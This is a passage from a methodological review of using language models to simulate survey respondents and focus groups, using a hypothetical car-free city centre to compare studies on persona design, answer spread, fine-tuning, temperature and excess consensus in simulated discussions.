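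The new method worked less well with GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger commercial model. After adjustment to the party results, its error was 2.22, compared with 1.91 for simply telling the model that real people often hold mixed views. GPT-6.1 Sol applied each departure to every question on an issue, which made the answers on that issue too similar.

More fundamentally, the method needs human toplines for the same questions, so it cannot replace a poll. Once a poll exists, the method can help the city study how opinions on several measures combine. Because the departures are random, it also cannot show which real residents dissent.

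### Covering the range of opinion

Sometimes the city only needs to know what objections exist, not how common they are. A representative sample is inefficient for this, because an objection held by 1% of residents is missing from more than a third of 100-person samples. In *Persona Generators*, a Google DeepMind study, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) therefore built programs that spread personas across the whole range of possible opinions.

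Such a program first chooses positions along two or three scales, for example support for the closure and dependence on a car, and spaces them out so that no region stays empty. A language model then writes a persona for each position. To find good programs, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to rewrite code repeatedly and, in this case, keeps the versions whose simulated answers are most diverse.

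The researchers compared the results with 1,000 people's answers to a personality test. The best program's personas covered 63% of the human range, compared with 52% for personas based on US demographic statistics and 54% for a program that Claude Opus 4.6 had written to produce diverse personas. Almost all of the new personas (98%) fell within the range of real people. They did not compare political opinions with human ones, so it is unclear how well the method covers the range of political opinions.

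In a test of a fictional food-delivery app, the personas raised practical problems that blander ones missed, including limited fridge space in shared flats and older customers who could order only by landline. With the same approach, the city might learn about a plumber who cannot carry a boiler on a shuttle bus. It could not learn how many plumbers object, because a program that deliberately fills every position will produce far too many people with rare views. Model-written personas can still be useful here, despite the skew that Li and colleagues found, because the program chooses the positions and the model only describes them.

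### Why post-training concentrates the answers

A base model has to assign some probability to all the ways millions of writers might continue a sentence. But the example answers used in post-training tend to share one careful, helpful voice, and later stages reward whichever answer raters or an automatic test prefer. Post-training a general assistant doesn't require its answers to differ in the same proportions as a population's opinions.

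Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured the effect on 10,000 answers to six questions from the World Values Survey in 12 countries. Each persona was about 60 words long and included age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and two broad measures of values. The models ran at temperature zero and had to choose a single number on each answer scale. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the human answers, so a ratio of 1 means the simulated answers vary as much as the human ones.

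Llama 3.1 70B was particularly informative because the developers of Tulu 3, a series of assistants based on it, published a copy after each stage of training. The last row shows the result after Ziaei also trained a Tulu model on survey answers. The Western countries are Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States.

| Training stage | Answers correct | Spread, all countries | Spread, Western | Spread, others |
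|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After example answers | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preferred and rejected answers | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After automatically checked tasks | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Second assistant stage plus survey training | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Ziaei calls this loss "consensus collapse". Most of the drop came at the first stage, before any training on preferences, and the later stages hardly changed it. Human ratings are therefore not the main cause of the loss in this series, although they may well be responsible for sycophancy. The first stage also created a gap between Western and other countries that the base model did not have.

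The base model's spread was too large, so some of the variation that disappeared was probably noise. Its answer distributions were still closer to the human ones than those of any other model tested, with an average Wasserstein distance of 0.52, compared with 0.71 after the first stage. A base model is worth including in the comparison if the provider offers one, but it needs a prompt that it can complete like a form because it has not been trained to follow instructions.

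The retained spread should be compared not only with 1 but also with 0.31, which Ziaei estimated as the average spread that the best possible single guess for each persona would retain. This level is low because people with the same description often disagree. The survey-trained model was well above it in Western countries but below it in Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria, where it retained just 0.11 of the spread. In those three countries, it missed differences that could have been predicted even from the short personas.

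Newer or more capable models do not necessarily do better. In the latent-predisposition study, GPT-6.1 Sol with demographic personas had less than half the human spread within each party, the lowest of the three models tested. Park and colleagues found that the older GPT-4o lost little variance with demographic personas, unlike Claude Opus 5.5. A large spread does not guarantee accuracy either. Gemini 2.5 Pro retained 0.87 in Ziaei's test, but its distributions were further from the human ones than those of most other models. The city should therefore run a few dozen questions with known answers through several models and compare the spread within groups and the distance from the human results.

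### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model for a particular task, can make a model better at finding the typical answer but worse at departing from it. Ziaei used up to 100,000 real answers to 15 other questions for fine-tuning and tested the results on the six new ones. Training a Tulu model this way brought its distributions closer to the human ones, with the Wasserstein distance falling from 0.69 to 0.55, but reduced the spread from 0.64 to 0.50. Always choosing the most common answer in each country would have been right 63% of the time, with no spread.

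The training method helps to explain this. Ziaei used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which presents pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. Here, the preferred answer was the respondent's own, and the rejected one came from somebody else. Suppose all the inner-district personas are identical and 70% of the real people behind them support the closure. In 70% of the pairs, "in favour" wins. DPO fits these preferences perfectly when

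1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)) = 0.7,

where Δ is the change in the log odds of "in favour" and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. With Ziaei's β of 0.05, Δ is 0.85/0.05, or about 17, which multiplies the odds by more than 20 million. Training stops long before that, but it pushes a 70% majority towards near-unanimity.

A reward can have the same effect even if it uses the real distribution. In another test, Ziaei rewarded a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, according to how common each answer was among people. With 70% of inner-district residents in favour, "in favour" would earn 1 point and "against" would earn 30/70, or 0.43. A model that reproduced the correct mix would average 0.83 points, while one that always answered "in favour" would average 1. Under this reward, the spread fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

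Ordinary next-token training on real survey answers has a better target because it rewards the model for matching the actual shares, 70% and 30%, so in principle it preserves minority answers. For the same Qwen model, it reduced the spread by only 0.05, even at temperature zero, which discards the smaller probability anyway. Suh and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict whole distributions of opinion, and Cao and colleagues cite that study as evidence that survey training improves agreement with human results.

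Cao and colleagues also found a problem with training one model on everyone. Their own method, PARADE, trains a small add-on for each demographic trait, such as a country or an age group, and combines the ones that apply to a respondent. They tested it on three models with eight to nine billion parameters. On the World Values Survey, the ranges across the three were as follows:

| Method | Individuals predicted correctly | Distance from the human distribution |
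|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts in the prompt | 37–40% | 0.23–0.27 |
| One model trained on all respondents | 47–48% | 0.29–0.32 |
| PARADE | 48–49% | 0.13–0.18 |

Training on all respondents made the models better at predicting individuals but worse at reproducing the distribution of answers. The models seem to have given nearly every simulated respondent the same answer. When all simulated respondents choose the same option, the distance between the distributions equals the average error for individuals, and for one model these were nearly equal, at 0.306 and 0.308. PARADE avoids this by using different parameters for different groups. It also worked for combinations of traits absent from the training data.

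However, PARADE's modules represent traits, not individuals, so two residents with the same profile activate the same modules. Cao and colleagues show the spread of answers only in charts for two questions. Park and colleagues provide the best evidence that training can restore individual disagreement. They trained Qwen 3.5 27B on other participants' answers to the target questions, then measured how much of the gap between ordinary demographic simulation and the human results it closed on eight measures of distortion. The median was 69% when the model was given interviews and surveys, and 28% when it was given demographic facts.

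The studies therefore differ in what they trained the model to do and in how much it could learn about each person. Fine-tuning on personas with little detail, using a method that rewards the most popular answer, is likely to make minority views rarer. If the city has thousands of residents' earlier answers, it can use next-token training and give the model each person's background, then check the spread of the model's answers to questions left out of training.

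### Attitudes a model will not voice

Some minority views disappear because the model refuses to express them. Suppose a city asks whether homeless people make the centre unpleasant, and 20% of real residents in group A and 40% in group B agree. The model simulates 100 residents from each group. It refuses to answer for half of those who would agree and answers correctly for everyone else. If the researcher drops the refusals, agreement falls to 10 out of 90 (11%) in group A and 20 out of 80 (25%) in group B.

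Statisticians call such answers "missing not at random" because whether an answer is missing depends on what it would have been. Adding more personas or weighting the groups correctly does not help. The error is larger in group B, where the view is more common, so the difference between the groups shrinks from 20 points to 14. Reporting each group's refusal rate would at least reveal the problem, since the rates are 10% and 20%.

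A model can also replace the unwelcome answer with an acceptable one, which counting refusals would miss. Ziaei asked, on a scale from 1 to 10, whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. The survey-trained Tulu model answered 1, "never justifiable", for all 1,544 simulated respondents, and GPT-4o's answers did not vary within any country either. The average among real Kenyans was 3.44. Qwen 3.5 9B kept the spread in its answers to this question after the same kind of training, so the city should test sensitive questions on more than one model. Researchers studying such attitudes may have to survey real people.

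### One answer or all the probabilities

The usual format is a single sampled answer per persona. Reading the token probabilities instead, where the provider allows it, removes sampling variation and keeps rare options that a small sample might miss. But if the model gives "in favour" a probability of 0.95 for every inner-district resident, the result is still 95% instead of 70%.

A model can be asked to estimate how opinion is split within a group instead of playing one resident after another. The question might be "What percentage of people in the outer districts would be in favour, and what percentage against?" *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) reports that Meister and colleagues (2025) found these stated distributions closer to human opinion than the token probabilities. Models are therefore better at describing a group's opinions than at answering as its members.

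Liu and colleagues confirmed this with three open models and World Values Survey data from 66 countries and regions. Stated distributions scored 0.84 to 0.88 and token probabilities 0.77 to 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. Stated distributions did better because token probabilities put far too much weight on one option. Both formats were about equally good at identifying the group's most popular answer, though their most likely answers differed on 37% of the questions.

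A likely reason is that newspapers and research reports contain many sentences such as "about a third of suburban residents oppose the plan", which a model can draw on when it states percentages. When it plays one resident, it has to give a single answer, and post-training has concentrated the probabilities of those answers. If this is right, the advantage should be smaller for new local questions that nobody has written about.

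Stated distributions can also contain too much disagreement. In Liu and colleagues' data, the average entropy of stated distributions was 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.77 for people and 0.17 to 0.51 for token probabilities. A model that spreads its percentages evenly will score well wherever people are divided. The percentages one model stated without a target group matched Mongolia better than all but one of the 66 countries and regions, because Mongolian opinion was close to an even split.

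Ziaei found the same problem when GPT-4o gave a distribution for each persona and a program drew one answer from it. The spread rose from 0.61 to 1.34, and the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.63 to 0.57. On the question about wife-beating, the spread rose from 0 to 1.02, almost exactly the human level. But on the importance of family, where nearly everyone agrees, it rose to twice the human level. Individual accuracy fell by 12 points. Some loss is unavoidable when a program assigns dissent at random. In the city example, even drawing from the correct shares predicted only 56% of individuals' answers.

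*Speak vs. Know* proposes a weighted average of the stated distribution and the token probabilities, to preserve the most likely answer from the token probabilities. Across six models and three surveys, the most likely answer in the weighted average matched the one from the token probabilities 95.6% of the time on average, compared with 71.6% for the stated distribution alone. But the total variation distance from human opinion rose from 0.288 to 0.338. That may be worthwhile for describing how a model behaves, but a city that wants to know what people think is better off with the stated percentages.

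These percentages are separate estimates, however, not a sample of residents. If the city asks about closure and parking charges separately, it can't tell how many people support one but not the other. To find out, it would have to ask for the percentage of residents in each of the four combinations of support and opposition.

### Turning free text into ratings

Ratings are a particular problem because many models choose the middle of the scale. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive used 57 surveys of personal care products with 9,300 participants. When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash played these participants and rated the products from 1 to 5, they mostly answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5, while most of the participants themselves had answered 4 or 5.

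The researchers then let the simulated consumers reply in a sentence or two and tried two ways of converting the replies into ratings. In the first, the same model read each reply and chose a rating. In the second, a program turned each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with reference statements for each point on the scale. The program then converted the similarities into probabilities for the five ratings.

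The distribution score below is 1 minus the largest gap between the cumulative human and simulated distributions. The ranking score is the correlation between the simulated and human averages for each product, divided by the correlation between two halves of the human sample.

| Answer format | Distribution, GPT-4o | Distribution, Gemini | Ranking, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number | 0.26 | 0.39 | 80% |
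| Text, rated by the model | 0.72 | 0.59 | 85% |
| Text, compared with statements | 0.88 | 0.80 | 90% |

This is a large improvement. A conventional model trained on half of the surveys ranked the other half less well, at 65%. But some of the restored spread does not represent differences between people. Suppose a resident writes, "I'd miss driving in, but the square would be nicer", and the similarities to the five statements are 0.30, 0.34, 0.42, 0.45 and 0.39. The program subtracts the lowest value from each and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives 0%, 10%, 30%, 37.5% and 22.5%. Even if all 1,000 simulated residents wrote exactly this sentence, the results would still show a range of opinions across the city.

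A good distribution score can be misleading. In one of the study's tests, removing the demographic facts raised Gemini's distribution score to 0.91 but lowered its ranking score from 92% to 50%. The simulated ratings had the right overall mix but depended much less on which product was being rated. The reference statements were also adjusted by hand for these 57 surveys, so anyone using the method for something else needs to test the statements on questions with known human ratings.

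### Why a higher temperature picks the wrong dissenters

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to get more varied answers. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, which brings the options closer together. If the model gives every resident of a group the same probabilities, the city gets these results:

| In favour | People | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3.5 |
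|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% | 95% | 81% | 70% |
| Group B | 40% | 10% | 25% | 35% |
| Whole city | 61% | 69.5% | 64% | 59% |

The figures look good at a setting of 3.5, but the researcher could find that setting only by comparing the results with a human poll, and many services do not allow values that high.

The larger problem is that the new dissenters may not be the residents who would really object. Suppose 40% of group A own a car, and 60% of the owners oppose the closure, compared with 10% of the other residents. Car owners then make up 80% of the group's real opponents. At the higher temperature, every simulated resident has the same 30% chance of opposing the plan, so car owners make up only 40% of the simulated opponents. A council that asked those opponents what would change their minds would hear mostly from people who do not own a car.

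If the researcher asked the same question again, only 30% of these opponents would oppose the plan a second time. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* measured this effect with Qwen 3.8 27B. Personas with the usual remedies, including a higher temperature, backstories and instructions to be diverse, switched sides on an issue between two runs in 15% to 18% of cases. Personas with stable departures from their party's position switched in 7.4% of cases, compared with 8.1% for real people over ten days.

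When training has made a model almost certain of its answers, a moderate temperature adds little noise. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of the answers from Ziaei's survey-trained Tulu model and increased the spread from 0.50 to 0.51. Replacing a random 5% of the answers with those of a smaller, untrained model increased the spread from 0.51 to 0.62, on a slightly different set of answers. But much of the added disagreement was probably noise, because the smaller model was right only 39% of the time.

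### Comparing the options

If the city has only census data, it can reasonably ask the model for percentages in each district and collect objections from a separate set of personas chosen to cover the range of views. Interviews and fine-tuning become worthwhile if the city plans to ask many questions. The gains below come from different tests, so their sizes can't be compared directly.

| Option | Human data needed | Gain measured | What remains wrong |
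|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written personas | Census facts | None in US elections; more model-written text increased the error | The model chooses the mix of people |
| Interviews and survey answers | Up to two hours per person, plus surveys | Standard deviation rose from 70% to 87% of the human level | Opinions still fit together too well |
| Stable random departures | Toplines and party results for the same questions | Correlation error of 1.65, against 2.15 for the best alternative | No clear benefit with GPT-6.1 Sol; dissenters are not real individuals |
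| Range-covering personas | None | Covered 63% of the human range of personality, against 52% for demographic personas | Cannot show how common a view is |
| Fine-tuning with DPO | 100,000 survey answers | Accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.9% | Spread fell from 0.64 to 0.50 |
| PARADE | Individual survey records | Distance of 0.13–0.18, against 0.23–0.27 for prompts | People with the same traits use the same modules |
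| Stated percentages | None | Match of 0.84–0.88, against 0.77–0.80 for token probabilities | Too much disagreement where people agree |
| Free text compared with statements | Some human ratings to test the statements | Distribution score rose from 0.26 to 0.88 with GPT-4o | Conversion creates some of the spread |
| Higher temperature | A poll to choose the setting | Almost none up to a temperature of 1 | Dissenters are random and change sides |

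## Running simulated focus groups without false consensus

Suppose the city wants to hear residents discuss the car-free centre, so it puts five simulated residents of group A, the inner districts, into one conversation. All five may well hold the same view before anyone speaks. In the silicon sample, 95% of group A supports the closure, so the chance that all five agree is 0.95⁵ + 0.05⁵, or 77%. Among real residents of group A, 70% support it, and the chance is 17%.

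The discussion can then remove the remaining dissent. Excess consensus is how much more often simulated groups reach full agreement than matched human groups. If 80% of simulated groups and 50% of human groups with the same starting opinions end in full agreement, the excess is 30 percentage points. The target is the human rate of agreement rather than zero, because people in focus groups also give in to loud participants and the majority.

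### How the set-up can produce agreement

A simulated focus group needs a moderator, personas, a turn order and a stopping rule. *Focus Agent* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical system. The researcher enters the topic, the length of the discussion, and each participant's name, age, occupation, nationality and personality. A language model acts as moderator, divides the discussion into stages and opens each stage with a question. Before every turn, the model rates how engaged each participant is, and the one with the highest rating speaks. The program counts 100 words as one minute and ends each stage when its time runs out.

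The moderator can suppress dissent without taking sides. At the end of each stage, it summarises the discussion to keep the input short, and the summary may leave out an objection that only one participant raised. The moderator also calls on anyone who has spoken less than a third as often as the most active participant. This makes silent participants respond to the others, though real people can disagree without speaking. In a pilot, Zhang and colleagues noticed that human volunteers sometimes had nothing to add, whereas the AI participants always produced something new.

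One model usually plays every persona in a simulated focus group, which can make the personas agree. If a persona includes only a name, a job and a personality, the model has to supply the opinion, and in a group of five it may supply the same one five times. Turn order also matters because the fifth persona to speak may have read four arguments for the same position, while the first has read none.

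If a program ends the discussion as soon as everyone agrees, divided groups get more time to converge, but disagreement can't re-emerge in groups that have already agreed. Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, avoided this by having participants speak in a fixed order until a simulated clock ran out. However, their models received only the last 1,024 tokens of the meeting, so an early objection would soon have disappeared from the input.

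Zhang and colleagues compared their simulation with five human groups, 23 people in all, who discussed digital well-being. The simulation produced most of the opinions the people expressed. That result is encouraging for a researcher who wants a list of arguments, but it does not show how many participants held each opinion or whether disagreements lasted.

### Replaying 100 human discussions

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of excess consensus. The human data were online discussions of a logic puzzle called the Wason card selection task. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and players must decide which cards to turn over to test a rule, such as "a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other". If the cards show E, K, 4 and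 7, the correct answer is E and 7. Only 11% of participants got their puzzle right before the discussion.

Shao used 400 groups to choose the settings and kept another 100 for the test. Each simulated participant, or agent, represented one real person and received the cards, the rule and that person's answer from before the discussion. Without that starting answer, the agents would have solved the puzzle far more often than people do. In the main version, Shao also used the prompt to instruct agents to defend their starting answer and repeated it at every turn.

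The agents could speak or pass. A discussion ended when everyone had agreed for two rounds, when everyone passed, or after 25 messages. Each agent then had to give a final answer. Shao ran DeepSeek V4 Flash in a chat mode and in a reasoning mode, where the model works through a problem before answering.

A group reaches full consensus when all its final answers are identical, whether right or wrong. In the 45 groups where every human participant had posted at least one message, people reached it 51.1% of the time, chat-mode agents 85.2% and reasoning-mode agents 95.6%. The agents' rates were higher than the human rate by 34.1 points in chat mode (95% interval 19 to 49) and 44.4 points in reasoning mode (30 to 59).

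Across all 100 groups, the gaps looked much larger, at 62 and 72 points. The reason is how the human data recorded silence. About 20% of the people never posted, and the data set kept the last answer it had for them, which could be out of date. One silent person with a different old answer was enough to break the consensus. Only 0.2% of the agents stayed silent, and all of them had to answer again at the end. The human rate therefore depends heavily on who counts:

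| Human answers counted | Groups | Full consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Last recorded answer of every member | 100 | 24.0% |
| Answers that people actually submitted | 98 | 52.0% |
| Only members who posted a message | 100 | 57.0% |
| Only groups in which every member posted | 45 | 51.1% |

Shao chose the 45-group comparison after seeing the results, and those groups had 3.2 members on average instead of 3.9. But using submitted answers gave almost the same excess, 34.0 and 43.9 points, so the choice of groups probably does not explain the excess.

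### Agreement without discussion

To find out how much of the agreement came from the discussion, Shao repeated the test without letting the agents see each other's messages. Shao also replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with the words "maple", "birch", "lantern" and "candle", so that agents could not simply recall the famous solution. The table shows the share of all groups that agreed on a right or a wrong answer.

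| | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People, last recorded answers | 11% | 13% |
| Chat mode, messages hidden | 26% | 5% |
| Chat mode, messages visible | 55% | 32% |
| Reasoning mode, messages hidden | 91% | 0% |
| Reasoning mode, messages visible | 88% | 12% |
| Chat mode, reworded puzzle | 37% | 43% |
| Reasoning mode, reworded puzzle | 25% | 74% |

In chat mode, seeing the other agents' messages raised full consensus from 31% to 87%, so most of the agreement depended on the exchange. In reasoning mode, it rose only from 91% to 100%. Those agents agreed mostly because each had abandoned its assigned answer and solved the puzzle alone. Only 17% kept their starting answer throughout, compared with 35% in chat mode. This failure is closer to persona drift than to conformity, so hiding messages would not prevent it.

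On the reworded puzzle, reasoning-mode groups still agreed 99% of the time, but three-quarters of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Copies of one model may make the same mistake independently, or one agent may persuade the others. Shao did not hide the messages in this version, so the cause is unclear. Either way, unanimity does not make a simulated group's answer more likely to be right.

When Shao changed the stopping rule so that every discussion ran to its full length, consensus stayed about the same, at 87% in chat mode and 100% in reasoning mode. An instruction to stay in role and defend the starting answer lowered consensus from 98.7% to 81.7% in chat mode, but only from 100% to 96% in reasoning mode. Repeating the starting answer at every turn brought no further improvement.

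The study covers one puzzle and essentially one model. A second model, Qwen3 14B, reached full consensus in 65.7% of all 100 groups, also well above any of the human figures. But a logic puzzle is a poor stand-in for a discussion about parking, because the question of a car-free centre has no correct answer for everyone to find.

### Discussions of opinions

Shao's supplement includes a small test on a question with no correct answer, where the error was in the opposite direction. Twenty people in a Japanese classroom, some with job-hunting experience and some without, discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring in five groups. The gap between the average opinions of people with and without that experience fell from 2.59 to 0.60. Agents that were not repeatedly reminded of their opinions closed the gap only about a third as much as the people did. Some of the human change came from reading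 about the subject before the discussion, but the agents still converged less than the people when Shao counted only the change after the reading.

This is a single run with 20 people, and it measures the distance between two camps, not full agreement. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) provides far more data on opinions, with a final data set of 2,788 people in the US in 697 groups of four. The groups discussed 107 controversial statements, such as "Euthanasia can be justified." Each person privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6, wrote a short post, chatted with each of the other three members in turn, then privately rated their agreement again. Digital twins received the person's demographic traits, first rating, reasons and first post, and simulated the rest.

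Without extra training, the simulated groups converged much more than the human ones. Given the size of the study, too much agreement is the more likely error on opinion topics, but Shao's classroom result is a reason to check for too little agreement as well.

When simulated agents converge, they may be converging on the model's own opinion. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) describes debates between simulated Republicans and Democrats about gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. The group also included a neutral agent, whose whole persona was "You are an American", to reveal the model's default position. After each round, every agent privately rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10.

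The neutral agent hardly moved, while the partisans moved towards it, mostly in the first round. The partisans shifted the same way when the neutral agent was absent. Even Republican agents talking only to each other became more moderate, although groups of like-minded people often become more extreme. When Taubenfeld and colleagues trained the model to have a more Republican outlook, agents with unchanged personas moved in that direction too. This is good evidence that the model's leaning influences the result. The models, including GPT-3.5, are now old, so the direction and size of the shifts may differ in current models.

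### How a slight majority becomes unanimous

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, borrows a formula from physics to describe conformity. Let m be the average opinion in a large group, from −1 if everyone is against to +1 if everyone is in favour. In the next round it becomes

m(t + 1) = tanh[(J m(t) + h) / T],

where J is the strength of conformity, h is the lean each agent would have alone, and T is the amount of randomness. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1.

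Suppose opinion is evenly split at first, with conformity J = 1 and a slight lean towards the closure of h = 0.05. If randomness T is 2, support settles at about 52%. If T is 0.5, the same lean raises support to 55%, 65%, 80% and 93% in the first four rounds, and it settles at 98%. Once conformity is stronger than randomness (J greater than T), even a tiny lean can bring nearly everyone to one side. In groups of five or ten, the change between the two outcomes is more gradual.

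Okawa found this pattern in groups of models that chose investments or judged other models' answers. At low sampling temperatures, a modest initial bias spread through the group within one or two rounds. Higher temperatures and a mix of agents reduced the effect. These agents were making decisions, not playing members of the public, so the city would have to test both remedies itself. As in surveys, a higher temperature also makes dissent random instead of assigning it to the people who would really object.

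### A procedure for the city

The following procedure separates opinions that the participants brought with them from agreement that the simulation produced:

1. Ask every participant for a private answer before the discussion. If real people supplied the personas, use their own answers.
2. Run the discussion once with each participant unable to see the others' messages, then again with the messages visible.
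3. Put the same participant into groups with different majorities, some for the closure and some against.
4. Let participants stay silent, and switch off any rule that makes the moderator call on them.
5. Ask for private answers again, in a separate copy of the conversation for each participant.
6. Count how many people who began in the minority still hold their view, and compare this with human groups.

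The evidence for these steps is uneven:

| Step | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| Private answers first | Used by Taubenfeld, Chuang and Shao; real starting answers are well supported |
| Hidden messages | Tested by Shao on the logic puzzle |
| Different majorities | Not tested in these studies |
| Permission to stay silent | Tested by Shao; agents almost never used it |
| Private answers again | Used by Taubenfeld and Chuang; effect on consensus not measured |
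| Counting minority views | Shao compared the spread of final answers, but did not track each minority view |

The best support for using real starting answers comes from *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026). They asked six models to predict how 391 people in the UK would change their opinions after reading Reddit comments. When the models received each person's actual starting opinion, five of the six showed no systematic error in one direction. Pohl and colleagues conclude that simulations without realistic starting opinions are unreliable, and they found no consistent benefit from demographic and personality details. The city should therefore pay to ask people what they think before it pays for richer personas.

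The third step shows whether participants follow the majority. Suppose the city takes simulated drivers who all oppose the closure at first and places each of them with four other residents. It does the same with real drivers in live groups:

| The other four residents | Simulated drivers still opposed | Real drivers still opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Messages hidden | 92% | – |
| All oppose the closure | 95% | 96% |
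| All support the closure | 45% | 80% |

Changing the majority moves the simulated drivers by 50 points and the real ones by 16, so the simulation adds 34 points of conformity. The 8% who change their minds without seeing any messages cannot be conforming, so chance or persona drift is a more likely explanation. If many simulated drivers had come to support the closure even among fellow opponents, the most likely cause would be the model's own leaning, as it was with the simulated Republicans.

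Shao's agents showed that permission to stay silent is not enough. The city could instead measure what share of people say nothing in its live groups and have the program skip the same share of simulated participants during discussion, while still collecting private answers from those it skips. Nobody seems to have measured whether this reduces excess consensus, but it would at least stop the simulation from making every quiet resident talkative.

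For the last step, the share of groups in full agreement is a crude measure because it treats a four-to-one split the same as a three-to-two split. Shao also calculated a concentration index, the sum of the squared shares of each final answer. It is 1 for a unanimous group, 0.68 for a four-to-one split and 0.52 for a three-to-two split. The index averaged 0.62 for groups of people and 0.94 for groups of chat-mode agents.

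The number of human groups limits what the city can learn. With eight live groups, the margin of error for the share in full agreement is about 35 points, and even Shao's 45 groups left an interval 30 points wide. Counting individuals who keep a minority view uses more of the data, but members of a group influence each other, so they provide less information than the same number of people interviewed separately.

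### Training on real discussions

If prompts do not solve the problem, a researcher can train a model on transcripts of people talking. Chuang and colleagues trained three small open models on the human messages from their experiment. After training, the models converged less, and their level of convergence was closer to that of the human groups, even with new participants or topics. Individual simulated participants still changed their opinions differently from people. This is the most direct evidence that training can reduce excess consensus, but the training required hundreds of recorded group discussions.

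Public meetings are another source of transcripts. Merrill and Srivastava collected 1.72 million words from recordings of an appeals court in Washington, a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand. They identified each speaker and labelled the purpose of each remark, such as proposing a motion or asking for clarification. They trained three large open models to imitate particular members.

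Training reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next words, by 67%. A program trained to recognise each speaker classified 53% to 61% of the trained models' remarks as genuine, compared with 26% to 38% before training. Attempts to hold votes also became more common in the simulated meetings.

But a model can sound like a council member without disagreeing with others as that member would. After training with the labels, all three models did worse on a score comparing speakers' positions with their votes, although the margins of error were wide. Merrill and Srivastava did not measure whether the simulated meetings agreed more often than the real ones. Their method also needs long recordings of each speaker, which exist for council members but not for most residents.

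### When political parties may use simulated groups

A political party might run a focus group to learn how voters form their views together or to compare a set of messages or strategies. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between these purposes, and for the first it requires a group of real people led by a human, however low the stakes. Under its guidelines, AI may help to write the questions or analyse the transcript, but it may not replace the participants, because the interaction between them is the evidence.

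For comparing messages, the requirements rise with the harm that a wrong result could do:

| Use of the result | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Internal learning only | Personas without data on real people are acceptable |
| Limited decisions that the party can reverse | Personas based on real data, preferably checked with people |
| Advertising, targeting and other high-stakes uses | A simulation checked with people, plus live groups or experiments before the party acts |

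Novelli and colleagues illustrate this with an invented campaign with three messages. The simulation ranks message A first and B second, but real swing voters respond more strongly to B. The party avoids a mistake because it tested more than the top-ranked message in live groups. Anyone using simulations to make a shortlist should also test more than the top-ranked option with real people, since even at the lowest level of risk, a good message that does badly in the simulation may never reach a real voter.

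Novelli and colleagues argue for the guidelines but did not test whether parties that follow them make better decisions. Comparing messages may also be harder for simulations than the table implies. The simulated customers in Chen's study greatly overrated a sales pitch compared with a neutral question, and a campaign message is much more like a sales pitch.

Some risks come from how the party uses simulations. Because simulations are cheap, a faction can repeat them until it gets the result it wants. Staff who rely on them for several campaigns may also lose the ability to interpret real discussions, for example to tell polite agreement from conviction. Novelli and colleagues would prohibit three uses even if the simulation were accurate: designing attacks by simulating another party's voters, discouraging particular groups from voting, and refining disinformation.

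A simulated participant can also add dissent to a real group. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tested this at a student assembly on making a university more sustainable. Most of the 19 members were already committed to the cause. A program followed their discussion and generated personas of absent people the decisions would affect, such as the owner of a small local business, along with their likely objections. The students found this useful, and some groups later asked an expert panel about the costs for small businesses. One student warned that such a tool could become a poor substitute for inviting the missing people. In the city's case, a simulated van driver might help a group of cyclists think of delivery problems, but the council would still need to ask real van drivers whether its solution works.

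## Correcting simulated results with a small human sample

If the city has to question some real residents anyway, it can use their answers to correct the simulated ones. It simulates many residents, asks a few real ones the same question, measures how far off the simulation is for those few, and subtracts that error from the overall simulated result.

### Why uncorrected answers are not enough

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, argue against skipping human respondents and relying on a model because it did well in earlier tests. In any study that uses a model's output in place of a human measurement, the errors may depend on whatever the researcher is studying, even if the output is usually close to the truth. For example, a silicon sample can have exactly the right topline and still greatly exaggerate the gap between districts.

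Ludwig and colleagues prove that a researcher can safely ignore a model's errors in every possible study only if the model reproduces the human measurement exactly. A particular estimate may be fine even if the model doesn't, but nobody can tell whether it is without some human answers.

They had five OpenAI models label financial headlines as good or bad news, using nine prompts, and then related the labels to share returns. The size and even the direction of the estimated relationship depended on the model and prompt. A researcher could therefore keep trying prompts until one gave the desired result.

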